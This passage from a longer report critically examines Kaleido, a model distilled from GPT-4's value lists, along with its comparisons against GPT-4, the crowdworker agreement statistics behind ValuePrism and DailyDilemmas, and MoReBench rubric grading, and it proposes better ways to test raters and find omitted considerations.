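The team started from Flan-T5, the same open model that had filtered the situations, and trained versions with between 60 million and 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The main version has 3 billion and took 19 hours to train on two graphics processors. Kaleido learned four tasks:

- **Generation:** write one value, right or duty for a situation.
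- **Relevance:** answer yes or no to whether a given consideration bears on the situation.
- **Valence:** label the consideration "supports", "opposes" or "either".
- **Explanation:** write a sentence or two connecting the consideration to the situation.

GPT-4's replies supplied the examples for three of these tasks directly. For the relevance task, they supplied only positive examples, because GPT-4's lists contained only items meant to be relevant. A model also needs negative examples to learn this task, so the team created them by pairing each situation with items GPT-4 had listed for other situations. For example, punctuality was used as an irrelevant item for making a dinner that nobody else likes. The relevance data has 437,000 examples, with about one borrowed item for each original one.

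This takes little effort, but it mislabels some items. Well-being or respect bears on almost any situation, so a borrowed "respect" will often be relevant even though the training data marks it "no". The opposite error, marking weak items as relevant, matters more here. GPT-4's strained items, such as the duty to respect others' property when opening a refrigerator without apologizing, all count as relevant because GPT-4 wrote them. Kaleido was therefore trained to reject unrelated items such as punctuality, but not the kind of weak item that GPT-4 tends to produce.

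Sorensen and colleagues trained on 80% of the situations and kept 10% for a final test. On the test situations, the 3-billion-parameter version matched the artificial relevance labels 88.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It matched GPT-4's valence labels 80.8% of the time. However, some of the test situations probably resembled training situations. One of the ten test outputs the team printed is about stealing bread to save a starving father, and bread theft is the most common subject in ValuePrism.

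Crowdworkers also checked Kaleido's valence labels and explanations for about 700 considerations. They accepted 92.0% of the 3-billion-parameter version's labels and 92.6% of its explanations, compared with 93.1% and 94.7% for GPT-4. Crowdworkers accepted Kaleido's labels much more often than those labels matched GPT-4's, which suggests that both labels were defensible in many of the mismatches.

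Kaleido generates explanations and labels as separate tasks, so the two can contradict each other. GPT-4 wrote its explanation first and then a label to go with it. For "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido generated an explanation that gambling may show loyalty if it is occasional or harmless, but labeled loyalty as opposing it. For honking ten times at a driver who cut in, it generated an explanation that honking may show respect for others, but labeled respect as opposing it. In both cases, the label makes more sense than the explanation.

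### From 100 candidates to a short list

The full system works in five steps:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidates, using beam search, a method that looks for the outputs a model considers most probable.
2. Kaleido gives each candidate a relevance score, which is the probability it assigns to the answer "relevant".
3. The program sorts the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Going down the sorted list, it drops any candidate whose score is below a threshold.
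5. It also drops any candidate that is too similar to one it has already kept.

The last step compares candidates by the share of words they have in common and by the similarity of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a phrase, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A candidate has to pass both tests. Because the program has already sorted the candidates by relevance score, it keeps the higher-scoring of two near-duplicates.

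The example below applies the procedure to five invented candidate considerations about lying to protect a friend's feelings. Suppose the relevance threshold is 0.5, and the program drops any candidate that has a word overlap of at least 0.5 or an embedding similarity of at least 0.6 with one it has already kept.

| Candidate | Relevance | Highest word overlap | Highest embedding similarity | Result |
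|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.98 | none to compare | none to compare | Keep |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.97 | 0 | 0.20 | Keep |
| Duty: duty to be honest | 0.95 | none to compare | none to compare | Keep |
| Value: truthfulness | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | Drop as a duplicate |
| Value: punctuality | 0.04 | not checked | not checked | Drop as irrelevant |

"Truthfulness" shares no words with "honesty", so only the embeddings identify it as a duplicate. The program compares values only with values, rights only with rights and duties only with duties. It therefore keeps the duty to be honest, even though honesty is already listed as a value, because there is no earlier duty to compare it with.

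The same thing happens in real outputs. For "Stealing candy from a baby", the system listed respect for property under all three headings, as GPT-4 had done for stealing from the corrupt corporation. The filter leaves this kind of overlap alone. It also misses some overlap within a heading. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it kept both "rule-following" and "law-abiding behavior" as values. (It labeled both as opposing the action, although driving at the speed limit is legal.)

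Sorensen and colleagues illustrate the steps with the example of biking to work instead of driving. "Being environmentally responsible" scored 0.99 for relevance, while "non-discrimination" scored 0.04. "Contributing to a cleaner environment" also scored high, but it counted as a duplicate because its similarity to environmental responsibility was 0.94. The valence scores carry more information than GPT-4's one-word labels. Kaleido gave convenience an 84% probability of opposing the bike ride and a 16% probability of "either", which allows for the occasional commute where cycling is easier.

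The team used an automatic search to choose the thresholds whose output shared the most wording with GPT-4's lists on a separate set of situations. So GPT-4 determined what Kaleido learned to write, what it learned to classify as relevant, and how strictly the program filters.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues compared lists side by side for 200 test situations, pairing GPT-4's list for each situation with another system's. Two crowdworkers judged each pair for correctness, completeness and overall preference. They saw only the names of the considerations, without explanations or valence labels, and the instructions discouraged ties.

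The figures below are percentage win rates against GPT-4, so 50 means a draw. The "concise" and "verbose" versions are the same 3-billion-parameter model with settings that give shorter or longer lists. The "one-pass" version is a model of the same size, trained on the same data to write a whole list at once, as GPT-4 did.

| System | Items per list | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
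| Kaleido 3B, concise | 5.0 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 39.0 |
| One-pass 3B | 6.8 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.0 | 39.8 | 49.0 | 39.5 |
| Kaleido 3B, standard | 8.2 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 55.5 |
| Kaleido 3B, duplicates left in | 8.2 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| Kaleido 11B | 8.3 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Kaleido 60M | 8.5 | 37.1 | 53.0 | 32.0 |
| Kaleido 3B, verbose | 11.1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 58.0 |
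| Kaleido 3B, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 64.3 | 81.4 | 51.9 |

The three largest versions of Kaleido beat GPT-4 on all three questions, though not by large margins, and Sorensen repeated in 2025 that the student model had outperformed its teacher. With 400 judgments per system, chance could move a win rate by about five points up or down, so the standard version's overall rate of 55.5% is only just distinguishable from a draw. The 11-billion-parameter version's 58.3% is stronger evidence of an advantage.

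### List length and judged correctness

The completeness results are unsurprising, since a longer list has more chances to include what matters. The concise, standard and verbose versions are one model with different thresholds, and their win rates for correctness rise from 32.4% to 58.9% to 69.0% as the lists grow from 5.0 to 8.2 to 11.1 items. This is strange because looser thresholds let in candidates that the stricter ones rejected, which should lower the share of good items or at best leave it unchanged. When the team scored the lists automatically against GPT-4's, precision did fall as recall rose, though that method also counts a good item as an error if GPT-4 didn't list it.

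Annotators may have favored the longer list because it looked more thorough. Both lists probably looked fine in most cases, and when annotators can't find an error in either list and the instructions discourage a tie, they have to choose on some other basis. The wording of the question doesn't explain the result, because it asked which system made fewer mistakes or had "a higher fraction of relevant responses", and a fraction shouldn't depend on length.

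The agreement figures fit this explanation. The two annotators gave the same answer about correctness only 45.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.052, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 43% agreement. Because raw agreement was also low, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. The annotators agreed more on completeness, with a kappa of 0.394, and on overall preference, with 0.170. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, is higher for correctness at 0.257, but still weak.

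Length doesn't fully explain the annotators' preferences. The 60-million-parameter version of Kaleido and GPT-3.5-turbo both wrote longer lists than GPT-4 but lost badly on correctness, so annotators did notice when a list was poor enough. Length seems to matter most when the two lists are of similar quality, as was probably true of GPT-4 and the larger versions of Kaleido.

The fairest test would compare seven-item lists from Kaleido and GPT-4. The team didn't run one, but interpolating linearly between the results for Kaleido's concise and standard versions gives a rough estimate. It puts Kaleido at about 49% for correctness, 51% for completeness and 49% overall, which is a draw. A draw with the GPT-4 of 2023 would still be impressive for an open model of this size, but it doesn't show that Kaleido surpassed GPT-4, its teacher model.

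Sorensen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the student's success, and cite other studies where specialized students outperformed their teachers. The first is that Kaleido is still a fairly large model and could generalize from so much data to become a strong specialist. This explanation seems incomplete, because the one-pass model had the same size and training data but did worse than GPT-4 on every question. The second is that the relevance score acts as a critic. The results support this, since the verbose version and the version without a relevance filter produced lists of almost the same length, but the filtered lists scored 4.7 points higher on correctness and 6.1 points higher overall. Removing duplicates helped by a similar amount. These differences are close to what chance could produce, but they all favor filtering.

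The team also notes the preference for longer lists and cites earlier work in which people preferred longer and more varied text, but doesn't adjust the comparison for this preference. They also didn't have GPT-4 write 100 candidates and filter them in the same way, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from training a student and how much from overgenerating and filtering. Overgenerating and filtering probably contributes more. At about the same length, the one-pass model did worse than the straight-line estimate for Kaleido by roughly seven points on correctness and six overall.

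### What the relevance score measures

Since GPT-4's lists defined relevance in training, Kaleido's score is closer to the probability that GPT-4 would have listed an item than to the probability that a person would find it relevant. Sorensen and colleagues note this, and to measure the difference they collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 considerations and compared Kaleido's score with the share of people who called the item relevant. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five model sizes, and even the highest means that the scores account for less than 10% of the variation in people's answers.

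The test was hard. The 700 items covered 100 test situations, or seven each, which is the length of GPT-4's own lists, so probably few of them were obviously irrelevant items like punctuality. Annotators agreed about relevance 90% of the time, which left little variation to predict. The filter could therefore still be useful for removing nonsense despite the low correlation, but the difference between a score of 0.93 and one of 0.97 is very weak evidence of which of two plausible items people would find more relevant.

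Kaleido's scores change when the facts change. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido treated consent as something that could support or oppose the kiss. When the team added that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposed it. When they instead added that Marco was sick, health, which isn't usually relevant to kissing, became relevant and opposed the kiss. They report similar results for the other variations they tried, but they didn't measure how often this works.

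### Contrived considerations

The team found no contrived considerations when they ran the system on their ten plainly good and ten plainly bad actions, but the wording of the actions made the test easier to pass. The good actions include giving to those in need "if you can afford to" and being generous "when possible", and the bad ones include breaking a promise "without a good reason". These phrases rule out the considerations that could have appeared on the other side, such as the donor's financial security. The test also wouldn't have caught a contrived item labeled "either", since the team looked only for items that supported a bad action or opposed a good one. Even if the 20 actions had been a random sample, finding no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

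Contrived items are easy to find in Kaleido's ordinary output. One of the ten randomly chosen examples that the team printed is "Showing my blind child a picture". In favor, Kaleido listed the child's right to access information, because pictures are a visual aid, and creativity, because the picture lets the child see the world "through new eyes". For honking ten times, it listed a "duty to express displeasure". GPT-4 might have written something similar, and the relevance filter had no training examples that would have taught it to reject such items.

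### Adding the considerations up

Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido to list considerations, but they also show how to turn a list into a verdict on an action *a*:

V(*a*) = Σ R(*v* | *a*) × V(*v* | *a*)

For each consideration *v* on the list, R is its relevance score and V(*v* | *a*) is its valence. Kaleido expresses valence as probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either", so the sum gives a total for each. A user can exclude a consideration by setting its weight to zero and see how the result changes.

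Three items survived in the invented example. If Kaleido is certain of each valence, honesty (0.98) and the duty to be honest (0.95) count against the lie, for a total of 1.93, and the friend's well-being (0.97) counts in favor. The result is 67% against the lie and 33% in favor. The duty to be honest repeats the value of honesty, and without it the totals would be 0.98 and 0.97, so almost all of the margin against the lie comes from counting honesty twice.

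The formula treats relevance as moral weight, but relevance is only Kaleido's confidence that an item belongs on the list. In the hospital case, the speed limit and the pedestrians' lives could both score close to 1 and so get nearly equal weight. The filter makes this worse by removing items with low scores. Most of the remaining items have nearly equal weights, so the formula comes close to counting the items on each side. Adding the weights also assumes that each consideration contributes separately, which Kagan called the additive fallacy.

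The formula did moderately well on clear cases. The team tested it on four collections of moral judgments that Kaleido had not trained on. On two of them it was right 77.9% and 75.4% of the time, where always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50%. On the other two it beat that baseline by less than two points. Delphi, which had trained on judgments of this kind, did better on all four, scoring between 78.0% and 86.5%.

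The formula may be more useful for finding disagreement than for settling it. If the totals are close to even, people who weigh the considerations differently will probably reach different verdicts. The team measured how evenly the totals were spread for 1,367 scenarios that another dataset had labeled ambiguous or unambiguous. With the best cutoff, this measure matched 81% of the labels. On a set of social norms, it distinguished controversial norms from uncontroversial ones 70% of the time.

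Neither use measures how much a particular person cares about honesty. In later work, Sorensen had a model write a short description of someone's values from ratings they had already given, then used the description to predict their other ratings. These descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They come closer to measuring moral weight than a relevance score does, because they are based on the person's own judgments.

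## Judging whether generated considerations are correct

Kaleido learned from GPT-4's lists, so any errors in them carried over to Kaleido. Sorensen and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, check a sample of the items for errors. For 91% of the items, all three workers judged the item good. How well that figure measures the lists' accuracy depends on what the workers had to decide and whether they would have recognized a bad item.

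### The question the workers answered

The sample covered about 3,000 situations, a tenth of ValuePrism, with three workers for each. A worker saw the situation and everything GPT-4 had listed for it, including the explanations, and answered two yes/no questions about each item. One was whether the item was good, and the other was whether its valence label was correct. (Workers could also report missing items, which bears on completeness.)

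The instructions defined a good item as relevant, sensible and reasonable. A relevant item fits the definition of a value, right or duty and makes sense to consider when thinking about the action. A sensible item has a coherent explanation. To decide whether an item was reasonable, workers had to ask whether someone else could find it reasonable, even if the workers themselves disagreed with it.

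This standard is easy to meet, because a worker could think it silly to count deaf students' right to education against the gift of a Bluetooth speaker and still suppose that somebody would find it reasonable. The standard matches the prompt, which asked GPT-4 for values "that people may hold", so it is a fair test of whether GPT-4 followed its instructions, but a weaker test of whether an item would help anyone think about the decision. Workers also gave one answer for all three criteria, so a "no" doesn't show which one the item failed.

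Workers were told to go with their instincts when unsure, and were also told that finding no bad examples was okay and might just be luck. The second remark is sensible because people who expect errors may invent some to look diligent. But a worker who is barely reading can also infer from it that a page full of yeses will look normal.

The pay suggests that workers had little time to read closely. The study cost $4,680, or about 52 cents for each list that a worker checked. Sorensen and colleagues aimed for average pay of at least $15 an hour, and at that rate 52 cents covers about two minutes of work. In that time a worker had to read around seven explanations and answer fourteen questions, which leaves less than nine seconds per answer. A worker could easily spot an item on the wrong topic in that time, but would have little time to see through a contrived reason.

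For the valence question, the workers had to judge GPT-4's label on the basis of its explanation. In the hospital example, "supports" is the correct label for the wife's well-being given GPT-4's explanation, whether or not the query justifies assuming an emergency. So the valence results mainly measure whether GPT-4's labels matched the explanations it had written just before them.

### Objections that rarely coincided

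| Question | Favorable answers | Items with three favorable answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the item good? | 97% | 91% | 0.04 |
| Is the valence correct? | 95% | 87% | 0.12 |

The percentages look excellent and the kappas look terrible. To see how both can be true, suppose that each worker objects to 3% of the items, picked at random. The chance that all three accept an item is then

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.913

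which is the 91% that the study found. In other words, the unanimous rate is about what we would expect if one worker's objections had nothing to do with another's. If all three had objected to the same 3% of items, the unanimous rate would have been 97% and kappa would have been 1.

The sample contained roughly 21,000 items. If objections occurred at random at this rate, about 1,800 items would have one objection, about 55 would have two, and probably one or none would have three.

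The workers' objections overlapped more than they would by chance, and kappa can be used to estimate how much. If *q* is the share of answers that are objections, the chance that a second worker also objects to an item that one worker has rejected is *q* + kappa × (1 − *q*). For quality, that is 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.97, or about 7%, against 3% by chance. So when one worker rejected an item, another worker still accepted it about 93% of the time. For valence, the same calculation gives 16%, against 5% by chance. Because the valence objections overlapped more, the unanimous rate of 87% is a little above the 86% (0.95 cubed) expected if workers objected independently.

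This makes 91% a strange figure for the share of correct items. Most of the other 9% are items that one worker rejected and two accepted. The figure also depends on the number of workers. If ten workers each objected at random to 3% of items, only 74% of items would be accepted unanimously, although the items would be no worse. If the majority had decided instead, more than 99% would have passed.

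Sorensen and colleagues write that 91% exceeds the typical quality of human-written data, and they cite several earlier datasets. The comparison is informative only if the earlier studies used the same number of raters and asked an equally lenient question.

### What skewed data explains

Sorensen and colleagues respond that low kappas are a known phenomenon with highly skewed data, and that the raw agreement is high. They are right that the skew matters. When 97% of answers are "yes", two workers will agree by chance 94.2% of the time (0.97 squared plus 0.03 squared). A kappa of 0.04 implies that the workers actually agreed about 94.4% of the time, so it doesn't mean that they often disagreed.

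But skewed data doesn't force kappa down to zero. With the same skew, workers who all rejected the same 3% of items would have had a kappa of 1. The reply addresses the worry that the workers disagreed a lot, but not whether they could recognize a bad item. The figures could mean that nearly every item met the standard and the objections were mostly slips, or that the workers accepted nearly everything, including the bad items.

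Switching to another measure of agreement wouldn't settle this. One version of kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 for every yes/no question, however lopsided the answers are. It would give the quality study a much better score, about 0.89, but it would also give a perfect 1 to three workers who ticked "yes" to every question without reading.

The team had workers check valence labels generated by GPT-4 and five sizes of Kaleido. This check provides better evidence because the smallest Kaleido made many more mistakes. Workers accepted only 72.3% of its labels, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's. Kappa for valence was 0.345. By the formula above, when one worker rejected a label, another also rejected it about 42% of the time.

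So workers can recognize a wrong valence label when there are enough wrong labels to find. This makes it more likely that GPT-4's labels fit its explanations, though the two studies may have used different workers.

The evidence on relevance is much weaker. Kappa was only 0.073, and few if any of the items were clearly irrelevant. It is still unclear how many contrived considerations these workers would have accepted.

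### Accepting a consideration and agreeing with it

Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people a more personal question about 683 of the considerations: "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" They recruited the participants through CloudResearch, a service that finds people for online surveys, and chose them for their varied backgrounds. Each item received about 45 answers. On average, 81% of the answers were "yes", but the rate varied greatly from item to item:

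| Situation | Consideration | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Firing Mike | Duty to uphold company policies | 100% |
| Preventing theft | Personal responsibility | 100% |
| Helping a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania | Compassion | 82% |
| Killing a potato to save a frog | Respect for nature | 24% |
| Somali pirates ransoming a ship to feed their family | Justice | 24% |
| Tipping your landlord | Duty of gratitude | 8% |

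These differences are far too large to be due to chance. If everyone had disagreed at random with 19% of the items, agreement on an item with 45 answers would nearly always have been between about 69% and 93%. The participants must therefore have been reacting to the items' content, whereas the quality study can't show that its workers were.

Personal agreement isn't the same as correctness, though. GPT-4's explanation for the landlord was that tenants might owe gratitude to people who provide a service, "even if tipping is not customary for landlords". This item could well count as good under the quality study's instructions, because someone else could find it reasonable, and about four of the 45 people apparently did.

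Those four answers could mean that a few people sincerely believe tenants owe their landlords thanks, or that a few people weren't paying attention. A low agreement rate doesn't show whether an item is a minority view or contrived, which matters because the lists are meant to include minority views. Asking the people who agreed to say why would have helped.

A "no" can be just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote that the pirates were trying to resolve economic inequality, "which they perceive as a just cause". Someone who rejected this may have thought that piracy is unjust, that the pirates don't see it as just, or that justice has nothing to do with it. Only the last is an objection to having justice on the list. Someone who thinks piracy is plainly unjust presumably thinks justice is highly relevant, but as a reason against piracy.

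Sorensen and colleagues weren't surprised that agreement (81%) was lower than the quality ratings (97%), since people can find an item reasonable without sharing it. That probably explains most of the gap. But the two studies also used different people and different samples of items, so the wording of the question may not account for all 16 points.

### Comparing DailyDilemmas with Reddit

Chiu and colleagues checked DailyDilemmas by comparing it with Reddit posts, and they did the rating themselves. They explain that they did not recruit annotators because the dilemmas might contain offensive material that would make people uncomfortable.

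The posts came from a forum that collects the most controversial stories from "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chiu and colleagues randomly chose 30 suitable posts from February to May 2024. For each one, they used embeddings to find the three dilemmas in the dataset closest in meaning, which gave 90 pairs. They then rated whether each dilemma was similar to its post.

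A dilemma could easily count as similar to the post, because it only had to meet one of four criteria. It could share the post's background or conflict, cover one of several conflicts in the post, describe something the poster might face later, or tell a similar story from another person's point of view.

In one post, a father of two small boys says his wife wants him to give up his regular Sunday game of Dungeons & Dragons. A dilemma about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected was rated similar in both ratings. One about a single parent with two jobs and a troubled child was rated similar in only one. One about a musician whose music takes time away from the children was rated similar in neither, though it seems closer to the father's problem than the single parent's dilemma does.

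The reported results are a precision of 81.8%, a recall of 90.0% and a kappa of 52.6%, or 0.526 on the usual scale. These figures fit the following table, in which a post counts as matched if at least one of its three dilemmas is similar:

| | Other rating: matched | Other rating: not matched |
|---|---|---|
| **One rating: matched** | 18 | 4 |
| **One rating: not matched** | 2 | 6 |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages, as 18/22 for precision and 18/20 for recall. The two ratings agree on 24 of the 30 posts, or 0.8, and chance agreement is 0.578, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or 0.526. Tripling every count to cover all 90 dilemmas would produce the same percentages, but at least two-thirds of the dilemmas would then be similar under each rating, whereas Chiu and colleagues put the share at half. In their worked example, they also score each post by whether it has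 at least one similar dilemma.

Precision and recall are calculated here by treating one rating as the correct answers, so 81.8% is the share of posts matched in one rating that were also matched in the other. It measures how consistently the raters applied their idea of a similar story. Neither precision nor recall shows how many of GPT-4's values belong on the lists.

The comparison is some evidence that the dilemmas resemble real ones, since about two-thirds of the posts had a match. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline, such as how often raters find a randomly chosen dilemma similar under the same four criteria. The search started from the posts, so it covered at most 90 of the 1,360 dilemmas, and those were the ones most like real life. If hundreds of the others were far-fetched, the test would not have shown it.

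Chiu and colleagues did examine the values in a second check. They picked five posts whose dilemmas matched closely and searched the comments for the values GPT-4 had listed, including synonyms and related verbs and adjectives. They found 60% of the values on average and conclude that these reasonably reflect the community's moral intuitions.

A word search is too weak to support that conclusion. Common values in the dataset include trust, respect, care and support, and almost any long argument about a marriage would contain at least one of these words. "I don't care" may count as a mention of care, and "child support" as a mention of support. The search would also count honesty as mentioned when a commenter writes that honesty isn't the issue.

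The search also doesn't check which option a value belongs to. In the dinner dilemma, a comment about how vulnerable the friend must feel would count as confirming vulnerability as a value for declining the dish.

Chiu and colleagues don't report how many values would have appeared by chance. They could have estimated this by searching the same comments for values from unrelated dilemmas. The 60% result would be impressive if 10% of those values had appeared, but would mean very little if 50% had. The sample is also very small. If the standard deviation of 14.2 points measures variation between posts, the average for similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%.

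### Testing the raters as well as the items

Both studies would have gained most from including some items that the researchers already knew were wrong. Kaleido's training examples contained plenty of these, such as punctuality as a consideration for a dinner that nobody else likes, and Sorensen and colleagues could easily have added a few to each worker's list.

Suppose workers accept a share *t* of the good items and a share *f* of the planted bad ones. If they accept a share *y* of GPT-4's items, the share that is really good is

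(*y* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the quality study, *y* was 0.97. If the workers would accept 98% of good items and 20% of bad ones, then 0.77/0.78, or about 99%, of GPT-4's items were good. If they would still accept 98% of good items but 90% of bad ones, then 0.07/0.08, or about 88%, were good. So about one item in a hundred could be wrong, or one in eight, and there is no way to know which without planted items.

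The planted items have to resemble the errors GPT-4 makes. Workers would probably reject punctuality but still accept a deaf student's right to education as a reason against a speaker. Some planted items should therefore be contrived reasons, and others real considerations with the valence reversed. Writing these items is harder than borrowing them, because someone has to decide which reasons are contrived, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

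*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for whole pieces of reasoning. The benchmark has 1,000 moral scenarios, some from DailyDilemmas, each with a rubric listing points that a good analysis should cover or avoid. Experts in moral philosophy wrote the points and weighted them from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each rubric.

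To test the rubrics, six experts wrote deliberately poor, middling and good reasoning about 30 of the cases, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. Five more experts wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. Their pieces averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the original good ones, so the scores didn't seem to depend on which conclusion was defended. But with only 30 cases, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

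In *MoReBench*, two experts also independently graded whether models' answers covered each point in a rubric, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. That is far above the 0.04 for ValuePrism, but whether an answer mentions a point is close to a question of fact, and the models missed enough points that the grades weren't lopsided. The 0.75 doesn't measure whether experts agree on which points belong in a rubric.

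A stricter question would help too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows how much strictness can matter. Zhu and Lazar reanalyzed the 11,450 points in the public half of the *MoReBench* rubrics. The benchmark's instructions say that a point should reflect what most good answers would include, and GPT-5.4 judged many of the experts' points too specific. It proposed more general versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and 44% of the points ended up with new wording. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

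In one of their examples, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The expert's point requires an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. A model's version requires an answer that considers the dog's welfare and whether dormitory or campus life would suit it. One answer failed the expert's version but passed the model's.

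Zhu and Lazar see the rewriting as a correction, which seems fair for points as narrow as some of their examples. But models chose the more lenient wording, and models then did better on it. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6 with the more general wording. ValuePrism's question, "could someone else find it reasonable?", is also at the lenient end, so we should expect high scores and little separation between good and bad items.

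It might be better to ask raters whether a careful person making this decision would want to consider each item on the list. Raters could then judge separately whether the explanation is true, whether the valence is right for the situation, and whether the item adds anything to the rest of the list. The last question would catch repeats such as respect for the law and the duty to obey it in the hospital list, each of which is fine on its own.

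More raters would help to separate slips from real objections. Treating kappa as the correlation between two workers' answers, the reliability of an average of *k* answers is *k* × kappa / (1 + (*k* − 1) × kappa), where 0 is pure noise and 1 is no noise at all. Three answers per item with a kappa of 0.04 give a reliability of only 0.11. The relevance check collected 18 answers per item with a kappa of 0.073, which gives 0.59. (The 18 came from three workers for each of six models, so the same person may have answered more than once.)

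Collecting eighteen answers for every item would be expensive, but most items don't need that many. In the quality study, about 1,900 items had at least one objection, and ten more answers for each of those would have cost about $1,400 at the study's rate. An item that one worker had rejected by mistake would then get few further objections, while a bad one should get several. Some of the undisputed items would also need extra answers, because an item that a fifth of workers would reject has a 51% chance of getting no objections from the first three.

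Baselines matter just as much when a model does the checking. Zhu and Lazar had models write their own rubrics for 100 cases, and a judge model decided how many of the experts' points appeared in them. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the experts' points, but LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Small models may be almost as good at identifying what matters in a moral case, or the judge may have accepted any vaguely related point. Comparing each rubric with the experts' points for a different case would show which, but the main results don't include this baseline.

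Using several judge models is a cheap way to get more opinions, but their objections can overlap much more than the Mechanical Turk workers' did. Zhu and Lazar asked three models whether the experts' points were general enough, and the models passed 57%, 70% and 52% of them. If their objections had been unrelated, all three together would have rejected about 6% of the points, but they rejected 24%.

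The models may share the same biases, however, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. All three judges also passed model-written points more often than expert-written ones. The models' points may have been better, or the judges may have been biased toward a familiar style.

On questions where people disagree, a model judge might also reject a consideration because it supports the side the model disagrees with. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on moral dilemmas and other topics without a consensus. The models often gave neutral answers when they responded directly, but were much more likely to take a side when they judged other answers. To test for this bias, the planted items should include some sound considerations that only a minority of people find important.

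## Finding considerations that the lists leave out

A list can omit the most important consideration even if every item on it is good. Sorensen and colleagues looked for omissions in ValuePrism by asking people what GPT-4 had missed. In one study, people supplied a missing item 0.35% of the time, but in another, people reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

### Two answers about the same dataset

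The 0.35% comes from the Mechanical Turk workers who rated the items and could also fill in any value, right or duty that a list lacked. Three workers checked each of about 3,000 lists. If the figure is a share of all these checks, workers made only about 30 suggestions in about 9,000 checks. Sorensen and colleagues conclude only that workers did not seem to find it easy to come up with missing items. The lists could still be incomplete, because workers may not have thought of what was missing.

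The 30% comes from the survey in which 613 people also said whether they personally agreed with each item. About 45 of them saw each of the 100 situations, so on average 13 or 14 people per situation thought something was missing.

Effort probably explains much of the gap. The Mechanical Turk workers had about two minutes per list and had already answered around fourteen questions about it. Suggesting an item meant extra typing, which they could avoid by leaving the space blank.

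The two studies also asked different questions. The workers had to name a missing value, right or duty. Survey respondents could report any missing perspective, such as a verdict, a doubt about the facts or a complaint that the list underemphasized something already on it. Some replied only "Yes", which doesn't identify any consideration. So 30% is probably too high an estimate of how often people could name something new, and 0.35% is almost certainly too low.

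Both groups saw GPT-4's finished list before answering, which probably lowered both figures. Someone who has just read GPT-4's list for speeding to the hospital will tend to keep thinking about medical need, danger and the law. The list doesn't mention the wife's say in whether to take the risk, although she is presumably in the car. Few people would object to adding it, but it is easy to overlook after reading a list that seems thorough.

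A better estimate would have to separate replies that name a consideration from replies that don't. Other people could then judge whether each named consideration belongs on the list and whether the list already covers it in different words.

### The check against the Universal Declaration

Sorensen and colleagues also compared ValuePrism with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They matched 40 of 41 rights in the Declaration (97.5%) to rights in the dataset, with privacy the only exception. But "Right to privacy" appears among the paper's own examples, so the matching seems to have missed it, and the dataset probably covers all 41.

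This is less impressive than it sounds, because ValuePrism contains 49,000 rights in about 4,600 wordings, and a right has to appear only once to count as covered. Suppose the dataset had a hundred situations about reading someone else's messages, and GPT-4 listed privacy for only one of them. Privacy would still count as covered, even though the other 99 lists would lack what is probably their most important item.

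The check therefore shows only that GPT-4 could name these rights, which few people would have doubted, and not that it named them when they mattered. The Declaration is also mainly about what governments owe people, so it is not much help with promises between friends, and it can't be used to test the values and duties that make up more than three quarters of ValuePrism.

### Writing the lists separately

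People can write their own list of considerations before they see the model's, so that the model's list doesn't influence theirs. Researchers can then compare the two lists and count the considerations missing from each.

Suppose an expert lists eight considerations for lying to protect a friend's feelings, a model lists ten, and five appear on both lists. Together they have found thirteen. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. The model found five of the expert's eight, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the considerations there are, its ten items are 62.5% of the total, which makes the total

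8 × 10 / 5 = 16

and leaves three that neither of them listed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

Some considerations are easier to notice than others, but the estimate assumes they are all equally easy. Nearly everyone thinks of honesty, so it will be on both lists, while a subtle point may be on neither. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small. In this example, sixteen would be closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

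The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same consideration. If a strict judge finds four matches instead of five, the estimated total rises from 16 to 20. Any comparison of separately written lists has this problem, and it matters a great deal in practice.

### What experts put in their rubrics

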